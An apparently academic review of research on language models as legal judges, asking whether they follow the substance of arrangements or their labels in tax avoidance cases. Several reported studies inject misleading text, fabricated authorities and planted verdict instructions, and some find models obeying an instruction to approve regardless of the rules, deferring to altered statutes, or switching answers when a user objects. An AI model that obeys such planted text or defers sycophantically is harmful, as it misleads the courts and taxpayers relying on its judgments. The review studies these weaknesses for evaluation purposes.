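In an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued that the models behave as they do because they learn the "official story" of law. On his account, they train on judicial opinions, which justify results by rules and precedents, and learn little about the motives and institutional pressures behind those results. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics, although those had affected the decisions and the precedent had not. A model trained on such opinions would learn that precedent decides cases.

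Judges may believe the official story themselves. Norton told Rapoport that if the law and evidence compelled a decision that would set a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it."

In tax avoidance cases, judges' stated account of how they decide is less misleading, because it includes substance over form. American judges have said openly since *Gregory* that they look past labels, so the doctrine probably appears many times in the training data of a model trained on their opinions. But an opinion leaves out much of the work that came before it. When Justice Sutherland described the conveyance in *Gregory* as "masquerading" as a reorganization, he had already decided which facts mattered. A model trained mainly on finished opinions therefore learns from many descriptions of schemes that already reflect the verdict, and from far fewer case files in which the relevant facts have not yet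 been picked out.

Posner also doubts that a model's stated reasons are the real causes of its decision. Spamann and Klöhn's results suggest that the same is true of judges, so this objection does not sharply distinguish models from judges. It still matters to a taxpayer contesting a finding of abuse, because rebutting the stated reasons may not change the result.

### Two readings of a formalist model

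The designer of an avoidance scheme wants a judge who applies the rule as written and looks no further, as the Board of Tax Appeals did in *Gregory*. If GPT-5 is a formalist in this sense, it would be easier to plan around than a human judge, who might sense that something was wrong and look for a reason to say so.

But an anti-abuse standard is also law. A judge who always follows the law will apply the two-part test in section 7701(o) even if every step of a transaction is legally valid. Such a judge might apply the doctrine more reliably than people who revert to a familiar rule.

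The choice-of-law result favours this second reading only modestly. An anti-abuse standard's only function is to override rules whose terms someone has satisfied, and GPT-5 never had to use the South Dakota standard that way because it was the only law on the question. The researchers could also score the answers, so they must have thought the facts pointed clearly to one state.

Experiments by Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, suggest a different danger. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced legal rules against justice in the particular case, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Posner and Saran had not managed to make GPT-4o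 less formalist. Katz and Zamir made the models somewhat less so by asking them to consider sympathy or to predict a judge's decision, but the models remained far more rigid than people.

Purpose differs from justice, so the finding may not carry over. If it does, a model might approve every scheme that satisfied a provision's text until someone showed it an anti-abuse standard, and then condemn every arrangement with a tax motive, including the lawful loss in *Cottage Savings*.

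An experimenter could test for all three patterns with an invented tax provision, which no model could have seen in training, and two arrangements that both satisfy its text. One would be an empty transaction like Gregory's, and the other a tax-motivated transaction that the law permits, like the mortgage swap in *Cottage Savings*. Some runs would include only the provision, and others would add a general anti-abuse standard. The table gives the expected rulings on the tax benefit.

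| What the model follows | Empty transaction, provision only | Empty transaction, standard added | Permitted transaction, standard added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provision's text alone | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| All the law in the file | Allowed | Denied | Allowed |
| The standard, treated as a ban on tax motives | Allowed | Denied | Denied |

The two readings of formalism predict different rulings on the empty transaction once the file includes the standard. The permitted transaction tests whether a model that denies the benefit for the empty transaction is applying the standard or would deny the benefit for any transaction.

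Even a model that passed would have a limitation. Sutherland had no anti-abuse statute to apply in 1935, so a model that applied only the explicit law in its file would have let Gregory keep her tax saving. A similar problem remains under section 7701(o), which gives a judge who relies on explicit instructions very little guidance on when the economic substance doctrine is relevant.

### Recognising text and purpose in judicial opinions

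A model might fail that test because it could not distinguish reading for text from reading for purpose. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this explanation unlikely for current models. Its benchmark, LePhilBench, uses US Supreme Court cases that produced exactly one majority opinion and one dissent. Three law-trained annotators read 220 opinions from 110 cases and answered fourteen questions about the legal philosophy in each opinion. For each question, they chose one of two opposed tendencies or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then answered the same questions.

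One question was whether the opinion followed the text or the purpose behind it. Another was whether it applied rules strictly (which the benchmark calls formalism) or considered real-world consequences (pragmatism). Both were among the five questions on which the trained annotators agreed most. On those five, the models agreed with individual annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Any two annotators gave the same answer 76.4% to 81.2% of the time, and the models agreed with individual annotators 75.3% to 78.9% of the time on average.

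It is useful to ask these questions separately because people tend to conflate them when they use the word "formalist". A judge who applied section 7701(o) strictly because Congress enacted it would be a formalist on the second question and might well be a purposivist on the first, which is roughly the combination that applying an anti-abuse standard requires.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models can reason with a judicial philosophy, which is harder than recognising one. They gave each model the facts of a case and a profile of an unnamed justice, built from the justice's earlier opinions, and asked how the justice would answer the key legal question. Each case counted twice, once for the justice who wrote the majority opinion and once for the dissenter, so a model without a profile would score 50%. With profiles, average accuracy rose to 61.7%. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 71.2%,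 while GPT-5.6 Luna barely improved, at 51.5%. Thirteen of the fourteen tendencies, including text-or-purpose and formalism, each raised average accuracy when it was the only one in the profile.

The models also seem to have memorized the cases' outcomes. Without a profile, they gave the majority's answer 91% of the time. The profiles raised their accuracy on dissenters from 9% to 41%, so they still usually gave the majority's answer for justices who had rejected it. A model asked to judge a famous avoidance case may likewise be repeating a memorized result, whatever reasons it gives.

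### Generative interpretation and its critics

A related debate is about using models to help human judges. In a 2024 article about contracts, Arbel and Hoffman introduced the term "generative interpretation" for asking a language model what a legal text means. Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit has asked models whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and what "physically restrained" means. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky has gone further, giving Claude entire case files and asking it to write the opinion.

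*Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, is the most sustained attack on the practice. They argue that its supporters have two gaps to close. One, the reliability gap, is that small changes to a prompt, a model or its settings can reverse the answer. They compare the supporters' experiments to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. Other researchers, including Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) in *Not ready for the bench*, have found the same instability.

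The epistemic gap is that nobody has shown that the models' answers measure legal meaning, and it would remain even if the answers were perfectly stable. Surveying an enormous number of breakfast-cereal buyers about the surface temperature of the sun could produce a precise result, but it would not be a measurement of the sun. Grimmelmann and colleagues are especially suspicious of the argument that a model's judicial opinions must be good because they read well. People trust judicial opinions partly because writing a persuasive one used to require working through the law, and a model can produce the text without that work. Grimmelmann and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and take no position on whether a machine could ever judge.

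One textualist quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* sees it as an advantage that models are prediction engines. She argues that they can predict ordinary meaning well if they have the right data on how people understand language. Her argument depends mostly on having that data. Daniel Ho of Stanford, in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), objects that people mistake chatbots for "a lookup engine for American English" and overlook how developers train and tune them. Arbel's *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) addresses open-ended standards by comparing models' judgments of reasonableness with those of ordinary people.

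The most substantial reply is Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Gap Filling* (2026). Grimmelmann and colleagues had written that no experiment could show whether a generative method was correct, since legal meaning has no accessible ground truth. Arbel and Hoffman used terms that parties had actually negotiated as the ground truth. They hid one such term in each of several real contracts and asked lay readers, practising lawyers and language models to predict it from the rest of the document and a scenario in which it would matter. Lay readers recovered the term about half the time, twice the rate expected from chance, while lawyers recovered it 59% of the time and the models 88%. The models' answers stayed the same across different models and prompts, and the models also did well on more than 100 further contracts.

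The models' predictions depended partly on the contract itself, not just on standard terms. When the researchers rewrote other parts of a contract to favour one side, the predictions moved in that direction, and when they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work and one-third from the particular wording. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and about 60% when it was unusual, which was still better than any human group.

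This answers the claim that nobody can test such methods, at least for contracts. It is less reassuring for substance over form, because avoidance schemes are unusual almost by definition, so the 60% figure is more relevant. A deeper problem is that the experiment treats whatever the document said as the correct answer. Suppose someone hid the substitution clause in the *Autoclenz* contracts. A good model would infer from the other terms, which described the cleaners as self-employed, that they could send a substitute. The experiment would count that answer as correct, even though the clause was false. Skill at filling in missing terms helps a court that trusts the document, but a court has reason to distrust a document that is a sham.

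### One answer to a contested term

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) raises a separate worry. Ambiguity collapse happens when a model is given a term with several legitimate interpretations and returns only one, bypassing the human argument that would normally settle the meaning. The paper accepts that models often have to settle ambiguous terms, as people and institutions do all the time. It argues that models differ because they apply their preferences at enormous scale, users tend to treat their confident prose as the final answer, and there is no procedure for appealing their interpretations.

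The harms they list are to the people who stop deliberating, to the quality of the answers and, over time, to the shared meaning of the term. Anti-abuse law is exposed to all three because its central terms are deliberately vague. For example, *Patel* and *Liberty Global* differ on when the economic substance doctrine is "relevant". If a tax agency's model applied the *Liberty Global* reading without disclosing it, that reading would affect taxpayers across the country, including those whose courts had never accepted it.

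Models can register this kind of disagreement. Zheng and colleagues found that every model they tested chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when the human annotators were split, and for most models, unwillingness to commit was the most common reason they disagreed with an annotator. The questionnaire offered that option, but requests for a verdict usually don't, so some of the collapse probably comes from how people ask. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) accordingly proposes changing the interfaces through which judges see a model's answers, to discourage uncritical reliance.

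Comparing several models would also expose some disagreements. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports that models lean towards different theories of contract, so choosing a model is itself a legal choice. Rizner recommends disclosing the model and prompts and checking important advice on more than one system. But agreement among models would not prove that a question was easy, since they may have learned the same official account. In a close case, Posner wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

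Arbel and Hoffman would let the parties to a contract include a "Choice of Model" clause, which names in advance the model that will fill any gaps. This suits parties who both want a predictable answer, but it would suit anti-abuse law much less well, because a taxpayer who knew which model would judge a scheme could keep redrafting the documents until they passed.

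## Whether legal judgments follow the facts or the labels and framing

Rewriting a document is usually cheaper than changing a business, so a reliable judge of substance should respond to changes in legally material facts and not to changes in wording alone. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) states this ideal as two conditions. If an edit to a case is legally irrelevant, the model's answer should stay the same. If the edit changes a material fact, the model's answer should match the one the law gives for the new facts.

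A useful test has to check both conditions, because a model that gives the same answer to every case always satisfies the first, and a model that answers at random sometimes satisfies the second.

Most published experiments change something other than a legal label, such as the emotional tone of the file or the phrasing of the question. Working out how to test labels directly helps show how much these experiments reveal about them.

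### A shareholder's advance to a company

Suppose Dana owns all the stock of a small company and pays $500,000 into it. If the payment is a loan, the company can generally deduct the interest it pays her, and she can take the $500,000 back tax-free. If it is an investment in the company's stock, the money she receives may count as dividends, which are taxable to her and not deductible by the company. Dana therefore has a reason to write "loan" on the documents whatever the real terms are.

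The test pairs each of two labels with each of two sets of terms. Under one set, the company must repay Dana in five years with 6% interest, whether or not it makes a profit, and it repays her on those terms. Under the other, there is no repayment date and she gets money only when the company has profits to spare.

| What Dana calls the payment | Repayment | Answer if the label decides | Answer if the terms decide |
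|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Fixed | Loan | Loan |
| Loan | None fixed | Loan | Investment |
| Investment | Fixed | Investment | Loan |
| Investment | None fixed | Investment | Investment |

When the label matches the terms, a model can get the right answer from either one, so only the two mismatched cases can show which it follows. Both are needed because a model that had learned from tax cases to distrust loans from shareholders might answer "investment" whenever either the label or the terms pointed that way. It would be right in three of the four cases and wrong only when the deal was called an investment but had fixed repayment.

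Running each version many times gives two measurements. The *terms effect* is the average rise in the share of "loan" answers when fixed repayment replaces no fixed repayment and the label stays the same. The *label effect* is the average rise when the word "loan" replaces "investment" and the terms stay the same. For example, when Dana calls the payment a loan, a model might answer "loan" in 95% of runs with fixed repayment and 40% without it. When she calls it an investment, the figures might be 70% and 5%. This model's terms effect is 60 points and its label effect is 30. A model that followed only the label would have a terms effect of 0 and a label effect of 100. Those scores would be reversed for a model that followed only the terms, and both would be 0 for a model that always gave the same answer.

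Courts weigh many features of a shareholder's advance, and the name the parties chose can be modest evidence of what they intended. A small label effect would therefore be reasonable if the terms were evenly balanced, but not when they are as one-sided as Dana's.

The example is also easier than a real dispute because it states the terms as facts. If Dana's contract set a repayment date and the company let it pass without paying, the written date would itself be a kind of label, like the substitution clause in *Autoclenz*. A harder version would put the contract in one document and the bank records in another, and the model would have to notice that they conflict.

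### Emotional stories and clear rules

The most reassuring results come from an experiment on framing, meaning wording or emphasis that changes how a case sounds without changing its legally relevant facts. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) uses nine scenarios about lending, emergency triage and grade appeals, each with an explicit rule. In one, a lender requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672. One version adds a vivid story about housing insecurity and personal danger, and another adds a neutral passage of about the same length about an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden. The lender should refuse in both versions but approve in a third, where the score is 700.

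Across 16,564 answers from eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points compared with the neutral passages (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). The main experiment told models to ignore the stories, but when Chun and Elkins removed that instruction, the change was +1.0 points. When they also deleted the rules excluding personal stories and placed the story among the case facts, the change was +2.4 points, with an interval that included zero. Unusual thresholds, such as a minimum credit score of 723, made no difference either, so the models were probably not repeating familiar cut-offs.

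The researchers describe the effect as about a hundred times smaller than framing effects in people. No human participants judged these scenarios, so that comparison relies on older studies of other tasks.

The models did less well when the evidence changed in a way that should have changed the decision, giving the right new answer 82.2% of the time. Chun and Elkins report success rates of 97% to 100% on financial and medical scenarios, where the rule usually includes a number. In two of the grade appeals, where the model had to judge whether a student's documentation was good enough, the rates were 44.1% and 55.3%. These failures matter more for substance over form than the success with hardship stories, because an auditor in a case like *Patel* spends much of the time deciding what documents prove.

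The researchers also tried three scenarios whose right answer was uncertain. In one, which depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points. The interval ran from −1.5 to +17.9, so the rise may be due to chance, though one would expect a sympathetic story to have some influence when the standard is vague. A separate set of five immigration scenarios with fixed rules showed a small but statistically detectable rise of 0.8 points. The most harrowing of the five, an asylum claim that involved torture but depended on a filing deadline, showed no change.

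### Material and irrelevant changes in criminal cases

Chen and colleagues tested language models, mainly GPT-5.2, on Chinese criminal law, using both changes to a case that should affect the judgment and changes that should not. The model had to list the articles of law that applied to a defendant. For the changes that should matter, they built 8,000 pairs of short cases that differed in a fact, such as the amount of money involved or the defendant's state of mind. For example, adding that a defendant had surrendered voluntarily brings in an article on surrender. On edits that should have changed the answer, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for matching the new list, and it got the list exactly right 69% of the time.

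To test changes that should not affect the answer, the researchers appended misleading text, including fabricated legal authorities and instructions to reach a particular verdict. GPT-5.2 returned the same list as before in only 5.7% of cases.

That alarming figure comes from a strict measure, since the answer is a list of articles and adding or dropping even one counts as a change. The researchers also report that misleading text turned 56% of the model's originally correct answers into wrong ones. Their breakdown for their own improved system suggests that such percentages rest on very few cases. In one of the two datasets, that system started with only three or four fully correct answers for each kind of misleading text. The results are good evidence that misleading text affects the model's answers, but they don't reliably show how often it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

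The improved system, LexGuard, has one copy of the model argue for the prosecution and another for the defence. Each extracts facts and proposes statutes, and a separate logic program checks whether the facts satisfy each statute's conditions. LexGuard raised the score on material changes from 0.74 to 0.84 and the share of unchanged lists from 5.7% to 26%.

This approach suits criminal statutes better than anti-abuse standards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LexGuard handles only statutory rules and leave open-textured norms to later work. To apply it to tax avoidance, somebody would have to turn "economic substance" into a checklist, and advisers could then design schemes to satisfy it.

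### Leading questions and rephrased questions

The wording of a question can also frame a case. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) kept each case fixed and varied how they asked about it. In one legal example, someone wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and doesn't know which office to name. The correct category is "courts". In some versions, the researchers asked the model whether this was a courts question. In others, they asked whether it was a consumer question, or stated that it was not a courts question and invited the model to agree.

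One study tested nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters on cases from law, finance and medicine. On multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55% to 62% of the time with neutral wording. Accuracy was 70% to 90% when the wording pointed to the right answer and 48% to 62% when it pointed to a wrong one.

Leading questions misled Gemma 3 27B more often than misleading premises did. The model was right 47.7% of the time when the question itself named a wrong answer, compared with 77.1% when the question was neutral but came with a premise that favoured a wrong answer. A tax inspector who asks "Is this really an investment?" may therefore bias the answer more than one who asks an open question about a file with a misleading emphasis. The effect resembles agreement bias, a model's tendency to confirm what it is asked to check. Agreement bias also complicates tests on tax schemes.

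Kim and colleagues also report that no model answered every yes-or-no version of even one case correctly. This is a strict test, because each case had about 63 versions on average. A model that was right 99% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get a perfect score on only about half of the cases. The more serious problem is that the models' average accuracy on these questions was 52% to 61%, when guessing would give 50%. Results from models this weak at the task are little evidence of how better systems would do.

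In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested rephrasing that did not favour either answer. They used 138 scenarios about whether an insurance policy covered a loss, and asked about each in nine ways. One question was whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", and another reversed the order to "no or yes". The most awkward was whether the model disagreed with the statement that the policyholder was not covered.

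Fifteen models each judged 138 scenarios, with nine wordings of each scenario. The model gave the same verdict for all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. The researchers warn that an interested party could therefore try different wordings until one produced the desired answer.

The result is a strong warning about the tested models, but most were small, and several had not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, but even without the four most troublesome ones, models were unanimous in only a third of the combinations.

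Agreement with human readers was moderate at best. With the plainest wording, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the participants' majority view in 83% of scenarios when the researchers used the most favourable cut-off. Always answering "covered" would have matched that view in 61%.

Neither experiment let the models reason before answering. Kim and colleagues allowed only a few words of output, and Purushothama and colleagues took the verdict from the probabilities of the first word. Current reasoning models may be much more consistent, and newer models responded to text and purpose under every prompt in the experiments on everyday rules.

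### Altered legal sources

A model can also go wrong because the legal text it is given is wrong. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,127 four-option multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. The models answered first from memory, then with the genuine documents, and then with altered ones. The altered documents had changes to details such as effective dates, exceptions or the relation between two provisions, so that the text led towards a wrong option without stating it. The prompt allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading.

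| | From memory | With genuine documents | With altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy, so the two stronger models were following the altered documents to the wrong answer, not just getting confused by them. Altering only a fifth of the material lowered the accuracy of the smaller GPT-OSS 20B to 35.7%, below the 53.9% it achieved from memory with no documents.

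Molfetta and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy towards authority, and note that larger models tended to resist the altered documents less. The larger models may instead have been better at using documents. A model that read an altered statute perfectly and trusted it would score close to zero on this test. Llama probably did best with the altered documents partly because it used documents less in general. A human judge given a falsified statute book would also go wrong, but could look up the original, while these models could only check the text against their memory.

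The models rarely rejected a document that conflicted with something they could have recalled. The risk of accepting a false document is greater in a tax audit, because a model's training data is unlikely to cover a private company's affairs. A model that reasoned faithfully from the file would probably accept an invoice for work that nobody did, unless something else in the file contradicted it.

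### Competing advocates

Advocates try to change how a judge sees a case, and a fair judge has to be open to persuasion. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how open to persuasion models are when they act as judges. They took 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. A judge model then received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and chose a winner. The researchers tested 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

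Each advocate appeared at random on either side, so a judge unaffected by the quality of argument should have favoured each about half the time. The researchers defined persuadability for a pair of advocates as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for each advocate and n is the number of trials between them. The score is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins.

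Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, meaning the better advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time. In the most uneven pairing, the better advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

Experienced judges had disagreed about these cases, so the figures do not show that the models made mistakes. Some of the influence also came from legal content. In a further test, two copies of a model argued against each other, and only one had read a summary of the arguments from the real case. The informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though by small margins. Still, a large company can usually afford a better brief than its employees can, so a judge who is easily swayed by advocacy would tend to favour the company.

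Argument order has no legal relevance, but when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The low end of that range may be mostly random variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, 11.2%, but without arguments it gave its most common answer in about nine of ten runs, so two identical runs would disagree roughly as often. The effect of order is clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With its larger reasoning budget, it gave its most common answer 97% of the time without arguments, yet reversing the order changed the winner in 18.1% of trials.

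A model can also score low on persuadability and still give unstable verdicts. GPT-5 Nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but reversing the order changed its verdict in 58% of trials. When the researchers gave it only an argument against its original answer, it switched 82% of the time. It probably scored low with two advocates because it could not tell the stronger argument from the weaker one.

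The one-sided version is closer to how a tax authority might use a model, since an audit file often contains the taxpayer's explanation but no opposing brief. Results varied widely by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in 7% or 11% of trials, depending on its reasoning budget, and GPT-5.1 in 17% or 19%. Qwen3-32B switched in more than 80% at either setting. An agency could reduce the risk by asking the model for the strongest case against the taxpayer before asking for a verdict, though the quality of that case would vary.

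### Why resistance to one manipulation does not carry over

Differences between models explain part of the variation in these results. Most of the models that failed on rephrased questions were small or old. But a single model can also resist one manipulation and yield to another. Chun and Elkins gave the eight models that ignored hardship stories a one-line instruction to approve regardless of the rules. Seven complied, and approvals rose by 51 points. In the one-sided tests by Suttle and Lillis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget changed its answer in 11% of trials when it saw only the opposing argument. It did so in 55% when the prompt also contained its own earlier answer, which made the argument look like a user's objection.

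The manipulations affect different parts of the task. A hardship story adds material that the rule does not mention, so a model can reach the right answer by comparing the credit score with the threshold and ignoring the story. A leading question leaves the facts unchanged but suggests an answer, and developers train models to respond helpfully to requests. An altered statute changes a premise, so a model can reason correctly from it and still reach the wrong conclusion. An advocate offers reasons, and some of them should affect the model's judgment.

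A legal label shares features with several of these. Like an altered document, it appears among the facts, and it usually comes from a signed contract. Like an advocate's argument, it can deserve some weight as evidence. The rule in the file also rarely includes an instruction to ignore the label, whereas a lending rule based on a number makes a hardship story irrelevant. Resistance to emotional framing is therefore weak evidence that a model can disregard a false label. The discouraging results with altered documents are probably a better guide. However, those models had no way to look up the truth, while a court file often contains evidence that contradicts the label.

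### Direct tests of legal labels

There seems to be no published experiment that independently varies the legal label and the real features of an arrangement, whether the label is loan or equity, lease or sale, or contractor or employee. Several projects come close.

Employment status has attracted the most related work. American courts already look beyond the contract when deciding whether a worker is an employee or a contractor. Most federal appeals courts use some version of an "economic realities test", according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Agency’s Gig Worker Flip-Flopping Weakens Rules in Court*. Davidov (2024), in *Using AI to Mitigate the Employee Misclassification Problem*, argues that existing AI can predict with fairly high accuracy whether a court would treat someone as an employee. He proposes requiring employers to get authorisation before they treat a worker as a contractor,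 so that the worker no longer has to sue to challenge the label.

Accurate prediction is encouraging, but it does not show whether a model follows the facts or the labels. Workers usually go to court because a company has called them contractors, so the label hardly varies between cases and a predictor has little opportunity to rely on it. A predictor trained on judgments also learns from facts that a court has already sorted out. Under Davidov's proposal, the employer would seek approval, and much would depend on who described the working arrangements and whether anyone checked the description.

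*Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) includes a case in which the label and the facts don't match. A food-delivery worker named Jiang had an agreement requiring him to register as an individual business and "contract" for the delivery work. According to the benchmark, whether a labour relationship exists depends on the actual circumstances, including whether the company managed the worker and whether the work was part of its business. A model that rules for Jiang may have applied this test, or it may tend to rule for delivery workers regardless of the facts. Distinguishing the two would require a second case with the same agreement but a worker who really did run a business.

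A single example in *Ambiguity is the last thing you need* (2024) suggests how a label can carry over into a model's output. A UK court found that a Mr Smith was a worker, although his contract described him as an independent contractor. From the contract, a model produced computer code that represented the person doing the work as an independent contractor. The model appears to have worked only from the wording, so the example illustrates the risk of relying on a contract but is not a fair test of judgment.

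The distinction between goods and services is similar, because calling a purchase a service does not make it one. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tasks, includes a task in which models decide which of two bodies of American law governs a contract, based on whether it is for goods or services. The task excludes contracts that combine the two, which are the ones lawyers argue about. *LegalBench* says a human lawyer would almost certainly score 100% on the rest.

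The closest match to Dana's payment comes from *LegalWorld* (2026), a simulated legal environment for AI agents. In one of its sample case records, an investor signed a cooperative development agreement with a property company in 2012, paid 10 million yuan and was to hold a 20% interest in the project. Over the next six years, the investor did not help run the project and received no dividends or financial reports. The record, kept for the agent playing the investor's lawyer, describes the arrangement as "nominally a cooperative investment, substantively a loan".

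That is the right kind of reasoning, but it is not strong evidence that the model followed substance. The lawyer's client presumably wanted the money back, so treating it as a loan also served the client's interests. The agreement described an investment, but the note on the bank transfer described a loan, so a model could also have reached the same conclusion by relying on the note's label.

A proper test could be small. Ten arrangements of each of the three types, each in four versions, would come to 120 prompts, fewer than the 162 that Chun and Elkins used. Writing versions that differ only as intended would be the difficult part. The parties to a loan with no repayment date would probably write different emails from a genuine lender and borrower, and a lawyer would have to decide which differences belong to the label and which to the substance.

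## Benchmarks built from legal tasks and decided cases

In most legal benchmarks, a model is given a rule and some facts and must work out the legal result. This tests whether the model can apply the law, but a substance-over-form dispute usually begins with an arrangement that already satisfies the rule. Few benchmarks test recharacterisation, which means treating an arrangement as something other than what its documents call it.

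*LegalBench* contains 162 tasks drawn from 36 collections of legal text. Nearly three-quarters of the tasks test how well a model reads a document, for example by having it determine whether a contract clause gives one party the right to inspect the other's books. The benchmark includes only questions with objectively correct answers. This makes scoring simple, but it rules out most hard anti-abuse cases, including any whose outcome depends on the disagreement between *Patel* and *Liberty Global*.

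Two other projects deal only with tax. Nay, Karamardian and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys*, generated multiple-choice questions on American tax law. Choi, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Taxation Perspectives from Large Language Models*, introduced PLAT, a benchmark of Korean disputes over tax penalties. The table sorts the most relevant tasks by the four component judgments.

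| Task | What the model has to do | Component judgment tested |
|---|---|---|
| SARA, in *LegalBench* | Apply a tax provision to stated facts, or compute the tax | None |
| Tax questions by Nay and colleagues | Choose the correct tax result | None |
| Canadian tax outcomes, in *LegalBench* | Report the result from the text of a decision | None |
| J.Crew blockers, in *LegalBench* | Recognise a loan clause that closes a known loophole | None |
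| Successor liability, in *LegalBench* | Say why the buyer of a company's assets also owes its debts | Joining related steps |
| PLAT, by Choi and colleagues | Decide whether a taxpayer had a good enough excuse | Something close to deciding on abuse |

### Statutory tax questions

Nils Holzenberger and colleagues introduced SARA in 2020. It consists of nine simplified sections of federal tax law and a set of short invented cases. Under one provision, a person legally separated under a decree of divorce does not count as married. In a case testing it, Alice and Bob marry in 2012 and separate under such a decree in September 2017. The model has to say whether the provision applies to Alice for 2018, and the correct answer is that it does.

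This would become a substance-over-form problem if Alice and Bob divorced every December to save tax and remarried every January. They would still satisfy the statute's wording, but a court would have to decide whether the divorces were shams. Such a case would not fit in SARA because, as Choi and colleagues point out, a solver can answer SARA's questions mostly by deduction from the statute.

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) used SARA to test newer models, including o3 and DeepSeek R1, and took account of how costly their errors would be. An answer counts as a substantial understatement if it falls short of the true tax by more than $5,000 or 10%, whichever is larger. In one case the true tax is $259,487, so an answer of $240,000 would be wrong but not a substantial understatement. This threshold is sensible for household tax returns, but errors about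 substance are rarely so small. Liberty Global's whole deduction, for example, depended on how the court characterised the transaction.

Nay and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-4. A computer program generated each question's names, facts and amounts and calculated the correct answer. In one question, Zahra dies owning property worth $41,000, and Dylan inherits it and later sells it for $37,000. Dylan has a $4,000 loss, because the law measures an heir's gain or loss from the property's value at the time of death. Across 28,700 answers, accuracy rose with each new model. GPT-4 did best when the prompt included the correct legal text, worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, but the researchers still rated it below an expert tax lawyer.

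Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because models have improved a great deal and external tools can fix many errors of calculation and simple deduction. More recent projects have moved towards specialised systems and professional work. *SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for German tax law, and *TaxPraBen* (2026) is a benchmark of Chinese tax practice.

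Even a perfect score on the 2023 questions would reveal little about a model's ability to judge tax avoidance. One type of question concerned "checking the box", the election by which a business chooses its tax classification. The model only had to apply the rules for that election. The dispute in *Liberty Global* was whether such ordinary steps could protect a larger scheme.

### A merger behind an asset sale

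The successor liability task comes closest to recharacterisation. A company that buys another company's assets does not normally take on its debts, so a buyer may prefer an asset sale to a merger. Courts make the buyer pay in four situations:

- the buyer agreed to take on the debts;
- the seller made the sale to escape them;
- the sale was a merger in fact, which lawyers call a de facto merger;
- the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller.

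Courts decide whether a sale was a de facto merger by looking at whether the seller's owners keep a stake, the seller dissolves, the buyer takes on the debts needed to keep the business running, and the staff, managers and premises stay the same. Some courts require all four factors, while others ask whether the sale was in substance a merger.

In two of the sample items, Big Pharma buys substantially all the assets of a drug developer called DW I, which then dissolves. Big Pharma takes on only the debts needed for continuing operations and keeps 70% of the workforce, and the two management teams overlap. People who used DW I's drug later sue Big Pharma. In one version, DW I's shareholders end up with an equivalent stake in Big Pharma, and the expected answer is de facto merger and mere continuation. In the other, they own no Big Pharma stock, and the expected answer is mere continuation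 alone. A model has to consider the sale, the dissolution and the share ownership together to tell the two apart.

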